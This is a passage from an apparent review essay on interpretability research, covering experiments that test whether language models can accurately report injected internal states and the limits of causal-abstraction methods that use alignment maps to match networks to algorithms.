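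Atkinson and colleagues then made 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and measured how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two patterns, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. The two groups overlapped, so the measure can't reliably classify a single model. In a more direct test, they switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and ran the other. Inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many components as accurate ones to recover the same share of their normal behaviour.

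This is good evidence that accurate reports and choices draw on some of the same weights. It makes it less likely that the reports come from a separately learned description, though the shared part could still be a stored fact about Macbeth's tastes that the model uses both to choose and to report. In that case, the report would depend on what drives the choice, but the model would not be observing itself choose.

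### From altered state to answer

To trace how an injection leads to a report, Zou, Sun and colleagues (*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, 2026) gave a model a prompt containing ten labelled words or pieces of words. They injected a concept at one of them or at none, and the model had to give the label of the altered position or answer "none". The researchers read the answer from the first symbol the model would produce, so the model could not infer it from its own earlier output.

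Three small models found the right position 54%, 44% and 66% of the time, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, compared with 10% for guessing. These averages cover only concepts that the models had located well in earlier tests. Some individual results were poor. With the digits in shuffled order as labels, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly reported a change in most unaltered prompts, answering "none" to only 13% of them.

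The attention step in each layer of these models has several parallel heads, each with its own queries and keys. In each model's middle layers, Zou and colleagues found 32 "gate" heads, about 3% to 4% of the model's total, that affected whether the model reported a change. One or two "router" heads in a later layer affected which position it named. When the researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs in a run with an injection with the outputs they would have had without it, the model answered "none" more often.

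The most telling experiment started from an unaltered run and replaced the outputs of two sets of attention heads. The gate heads were given their outputs from an injection at one position, and the router heads were given theirs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' injection position on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' on 3% to 5%, so the reports depended on these internal signals. However, the router heads carry the position of the injection, so the experiment doesn't explain how a model names the concept.

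Zou and colleagues also injected random patterns of the same size as the concept patterns, and the models located these less often than chance. So the rule that only checks whether activations are large can't explain the results, though a more complicated detector might. Zou and colleagues see no conflict between detecting an anomaly and introspecting, provided the report meets Lindsey's criteria.

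Macar and colleagues found features that produce "no" by default and earlier features that suppress them when there is evidence of an injection. If models answer this way, a "no" may mean only that the evidence was too weak to overcome the default.

### When the model says no

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of a language model's reports depending on the states they describe. They injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B processed an earlier exchange, then removed it before asking the model whether anyone had injected one. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When they added a document explaining how a model might gain access to its earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one.

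The researchers also converted the activations at intermediate layers into word probabilities, as if each layer were the last. These probabilities showed clear signs of the injection even when the model's final answer was no, but the signs faded in the last two or three layers. With the most favourable prompt, the researchers could often tell from a late layer which of nine concepts they had injected, but they never correctly identified cats or bread.

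The explanatory document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B, lowering its accuracy from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that the document doesn't simply reveal a hidden ability. Injections also changed Qwen's answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. Some of the increase in "yes" answers may therefore reflect a general effect on uncertain answers. Still, a plain question clearly didn't elicit information that another prompt did, so it fails Shanks and St. John's Sensitivity Criterion.

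Negative results can be hard to interpret. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion weights whether their computation had been altered. A randomly chosen altered run got a higher detection score than a randomly chosen unaltered run 50.07% of the time, counting ties as half, which is about what guessing would give. In the two models where Ferrara calibrated the strength of the intervention, a linear probe detected it with 95.8% and 75% accuracy. One model always gave the same answer, but its stated confidence dropped when Ferrara had altered its computation.

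Ferrara checked that the test could detect accurate reports by running it on a model trained to recognise such interventions, and the model was right on all 200 trials. This rules out a fault in the scoring, but it doesn't show that the questions were good enough to draw out what an untrained model could report.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar gap. The researchers injected what they call a pain state into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, a probe could decode it where the model formed its answer, and the model could learn to name it without error. But apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points, no method of asking produced more reports of the state than matched controls did.

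### Ratings that follow the question

Asking about a state can also change it. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models with 1 to 27 billion weights rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were after each turn of a conversation. They compared the ratings with probes for the same four states, which they had checked by showing that pushing the activations along a probe's direction changed the tone of the model's writing. (They take no position on whether the models feel anything.)

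The probe explained about 2% of the variation in ratings when the researchers read it over the model's last response, before the question, and 13.6% when they read it just after the question. Both figures are averages over only those combinations of model and state with a reliable positive association. The question moved the probe's reading by about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the response moved it just as far. The later reading may also be more closely related to the rating because the model is about to produce the number, so the probe may partly pick up the rating itself.

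In Martorell and Bianchi's experiment, the ratings still had some causal connection to the probed states. Pushing a model's activations along the relevant direction changed its rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32, close to the 8 expected from picking one of the four probes at random. A model's answer to a question like "how happy are you?" depended on its internal state, but usually not specifically on the state it was asked about, and mostly on its state after the question.

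### What setting the state adds

Psychologists can change what a person sees or does, but as Ferrara points out, they can't set a particular representation inside her and then ask her about it. Swapping the photographs also changed what Johansson's participants were looking at. With a language model, researchers can keep every word the same, change only the state, and count how often the model reports a change when they made none. A probe can show whether the information was there to report, and swapping the outputs of individual attention heads can show how that information reached the answer.

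The closest animal experiments are those that stimulated MT. The monkeys responded as if they had seen motion, but experimenters could not ask them whether the motion came from the screen or the electrode. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a model that takes images as well as text often reported an injected concept as something visible in the picture. Under one prompt, pushing the model towards "yes" made it report more injections without making it better at naming them, so the number of detections alone can exaggerate how much information a model has about them.

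States that researchers create may also differ from those a model enters on its own, as Grant and colleagues found for other interventions. A model may be able to detect a pattern inserted into its activations without being able to describe its ordinary calculations, such as how it adds. Researchers could test whether its reports depend on those calculations by taking a model that correctly describes how it adds, changing the method without changing the answers, and checking whether the description changes too.

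## Does access to internal states settle the format?

Anderson thought that physiological data might settle the questions about format that behaviour leaves open. Access to internal states is most likely to settle them in artificial networks, where researchers can read and change every activation, so these networks are the best place to test the idea.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing guesses about how a network computes something. For two-digit addition, one guess is that the network uses the schoolbook algorithm, which has a variable for whether there is a 1 to carry. Roughly, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if each of its variables corresponds to some part of the network's activity, and changing that part has the same effect as changing the variable.

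An interchange intervention tests whether part of a network's internal state holds a particular variable. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and 18 + 11, which doesn't. In the schoolbook algorithm, copying the carry variable from the second sum into the first would change the answer from 91 to 81. Researchers therefore run the network on both sums, copy the internal state thought to hold the carry from the second run into the first, and check whether the network outputs 81.

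A variable may not have neurons to itself, so researchers also need an alignment map. This is a one-to-one function φ that rewrites a layer's activations h as a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the variable. They apply φ to both runs, copy the variable's numbers across, use φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations, and let the network finish. In the common version that *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes, φ is a rotation, and a computer adjusts the rotation until the swaps have the predicted effects. The network's own weights stay fixed. The score is

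interchange accuracy = (swaps that give the output the algorithm predicts) / (all swaps)

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses this kind of analysis to study how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts.

The method can do what Anderson hoped for. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave small networks three pairs of short lists of numbers. The right answer was "true" if the middle pair matched and at least one of the other pairs did too. At least two algorithms always give the right answer. One checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answers "true" if either check succeeds. Another checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair matches, and answers "true" only if both checks succeed.

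Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use the first algorithm and others to use the second. All of them were right more than 99.9% of the time, so it was almost impossible to tell from their answers which algorithm they had learned. But when the map was a rotation, the algorithm a network had learned scored perfectly or nearly perfectly at the layer where it was trained to appear, while the other algorithm scored only about 0.75 or 0.65.

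They then replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network, which can bend the space of activations as well as turn it. Both algorithms now fitted nearly perfectly, although each network being studied had learned only one of them.

### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that performs the task if φ can be any one-to-one function.

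The possible inputs must form a finite or infinite list, as they do for text and digital images. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer. For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of that layer's activations must make the network give that answer. The network must be deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer. Finally, the network must get the task right on every input.

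Most of these assumptions are plausible for real networks. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random starting weights almost certainly keep all inputs distinct. Among 1.28 million inputs to one of their small trained networks, they found no two with the same activations. The assumption about reachable answers can fail in principle for a model with a very large vocabulary, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their tokens.

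The proof in effect builds a lookup table, and a task with two bits is enough to show how. Suppose a network has to answer "yes" when exactly one of two bits is 1. Its hidden layer simply holds the two bits, and the rest of the network answers "yes" if their sum lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Now take an algorithm that first works out whether the bits are equal and then gives the opposite answer. No single activation in the hidden layer says whether the bits are equal, but we can write a map that makes the algorithm fit. Number the four inputs and let φ replace each hidden state with its number, written twice:

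(0, 0) → (1, 1)
(0, 1) → (2, 2)
(1, 0) → (3, 3)
(1, 1) → (4, 4)

We let the first number stand for the variable "equal or not". If we copy it from a run on 0, 1 into a run on 1, 1, we get (2, 4). No input produces this code, so we can choose which hidden state it turns back into. The copied 2 means "not equal", so the algorithm predicts "yes". We therefore choose (0.4, 0.6), which adds up to 1, and the network outputs "yes". There are 12 such mixed codes, and we can give each its own hidden state because infinitely many pairs of numbers lead to each answer.

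A different algorithm might check whether at least one bit is 1, then answer "yes" unless both are. For the same swap it predicts "no", since the run that receives the copied value has two 1s. To make this algorithm fit, we send (2, 4) to (0.1, 0.1) instead, and change any other entries on which the algorithms disagree. The network is unchanged, so the table alone determines which algorithm fits, much as Hewitt and Liang's larger probe could learn random labels by itself.

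The theorem covers only swaps of values that the network reaches in some run, including runs that already contain a swap. It doesn't guarantee a match if an experimenter sets the variable to an unreached value between those.

### Alignment without learning

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on networks whose weights were still random. One task was to say whether two pairs of lists either both matched or both differed. In a network with three layers of 16 units, the most flexible map reached an interchange accuracy of over 80% in the best of five attempts, compared with about 50% for guessing, even though an untrained network should not contain the algorithm.

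The results were more striking in Pythia, a family of open language models. The researchers gave the models sentences that introduced two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and broke off at "Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for who is giving. Pythia models with random weights aligned with this algorithm almost perfectly at every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, even though none of them could do the task.

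Strictly, the theorem doesn't predict these results, because it assumes a network that gets the task right. The results are more worrying in practice, because they show that a map can supply an ability the network lacks. But flexible maps can't fit everything. An algorithm that copied the first list into a variable never scored much above 50%. The map could fit 1,000 training examples of this algorithm with over 99% accuracy, but it reached no more than 55% on 1.28 million, probably because it was too small to represent such a complicated function.

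### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly from the start of training. Linear maps also distinguished the two algorithms in the networks with three pairs of lists.

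Allowing only linear maps can miss variables, because networks may not store everything linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues in which language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. If a linear map fails, the variable may be absent or may be stored in a form that a linear map can't recover. The restriction also assumes part of what the test is supposed to discover, since a researcher who has ruled out nonlinear formats in advance can't use the test to find out whether a network's format is linear. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them towards the linear view, but that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument.

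Linear maps can also find things that aren't there, as *Parasite Features* shows. Suppose one activation, g, is −1 after a masculine subject and 1 after a feminine one, but nothing later in the network reads it. Another, n, controls the verb, giving "is" when it is negative and "are" when it is positive. All the subjects are singular, so n is always −0.5. Rotating by 45° produces two new numbers:

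u = (g + n)/√2
v = (g − n)/√2

If we copy u from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man and rotate back, n becomes 0.5 and the network outputs "are". Copying u the other way changes n to −1.5, and the network outputs "is". The swaps make it look as if feminine subjects take plural verbs, but without a swap the network outputs "is" after "the woman".

The researchers produced this effect in a real Pythia model, using a rotation followed by a linear change to only two of the resulting numbers. With the same kind of map, they found an apparent carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, where rotations alone had failed. But when they removed the two dimensions the map had found, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Removing random pairs of dimensions gave about the same accuracy. This isn't conclusive, because other parts of the model might have compensated.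 The model may also represent the carry non-linearly somewhere else. Still, the swaps alone would have been convincing evidence of a variable that the model barely seems to use. Rotations can also produce false matches, but only under stricter conditions.

Another remedy is to require the map to work on unseen inputs. In the Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, the flexible map failed completely on the random network but still worked perfectly on the trained one. A lookup table would be expected to fail in the same way, because it has no entries for new names.

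Testing on unseen inputs is probably the most useful safeguard, but researchers have to decide which differences between training and testing matter. Changing only the sentences would not have exposed the random network. Even a map that generalises may not identify the right algorithm. When the networks with three pairs of lists were tested on newly drawn numbers, the flexible map still fitted both algorithms.

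A third possibility is to prefer the simplest account that works. Results from the Pythia models give this some support, since simpler maps became good enough as training went on. But there is no agreed way to weigh simplicity against accuracy, for example when a linear map scores 85% and a two-layer map scores 95%. Researchers who used probes argued over a similar trade-off for years without settling it. A network also may not use the simplest method available.

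### Too many explanations

Even without a flexible map, one network can fit several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on the two-bit task. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for circuits, which are parts that can do the task with everything else removed. They found 85 that worked perfectly. On average, the units of each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways.

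They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for groups of units where swaps had the predicted effects. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a combined total of 159 ways.

These totals somewhat overstate the problem. A circuit that can do the task alone may not be what the whole network relies on, so the 85 circuits passed only a behavioural test of part of the network. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. However, two different algorithms passed a test of internal causes in the same network, which is harder to dismiss.

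Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect placements for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four tasks. Simplicity didn't single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues ask why anyone should reject an entirely different account because it has one more node. They suggest a stricter standard that would require researchers to account for every part of the network or justify leaving it out.

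One can also accept leaving the format unsettled. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. An engineer may likewise be happy with any explanation that lets her predict or control a network. It may also be possible to compare networks without first choosing an explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a method for estimating whether two networks share an explanation, but this would tell us only that they use the same format, not which format it is.

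### Comparing the two theorems

Anderson's theorem concerns two systems that behave the same but have different internal states, while the theorem about alignment maps concerns a single system whose states we already know. Internal access therefore removes much of the uncertainty that worried Anderson. Nobody could tell the two flash-counting machines apart by their beeps, but anyone who opened them after 8 flashes would see the stored number change from 8 to 16 in one and from 3 to 4 in the other, which stores exponents.

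Access to internal states can also rule out algorithms that need information the system has lost. In the two-bit task, the inputs 0, 1 and 1, 0 have the same answer, so behaviour can't show whether the network still distinguishes them halfway through. If both inputs produce identical activations at some layer, no map can recover the difference, and the network can't be running an algorithm that needs it at that point. Neither theorem covers such cases, because Anderson's translation between formats must preserve every distinction and the alignment theorem assumes that every layer does so.

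Internal access doesn't supply a way of reading the states. If we apply the map φ(x) = 2ˣ to the second machine, which goes from 3 to 4, its states become 8 and 16, and adding 1 becomes doubling. It then doubles a count just as the first machine does. A linear map couldn't produce this match for every number of flashes, because exponents are evenly spaced and powers of two aren't. So whether the second machine stores exponents, or stores counts in an unusual code, depends on which maps we allow. More generally, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that one-to-one translations let researchers carry a causal abstraction over to a recoded version of the model. Anderson's translation did the same for behaviour.

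Both theorems depend on ignoring how much computation the translation takes. Anderson at least required that a computer could calculate the translation, whereas the alignment theorem requires only that the map exist. The newer problem is also harder in one respect. Reaction times could count against Anderson's translation because it happens inside the person, but no measurement of the network's speed could count against an alignment map, which exists only in the researcher's analysis.

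A reason to prefer one map must come from somewhere else, most plausibly from how the rest of the system uses the state. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani propose that a representation's format depends on which transformations it can undergo. If so, the second machine's adding 1 is a reason to call its states exponents, though not quite a decisive one, because the part that beeps has to turn the 4 back into 16. Anderson's own example of decisive evidence, a grid of brain activity in the shape of an imagined object, needs a similar assumption, because the grid works as a picture only if the processes that read it treat neighbouring cells as neighbouring points.
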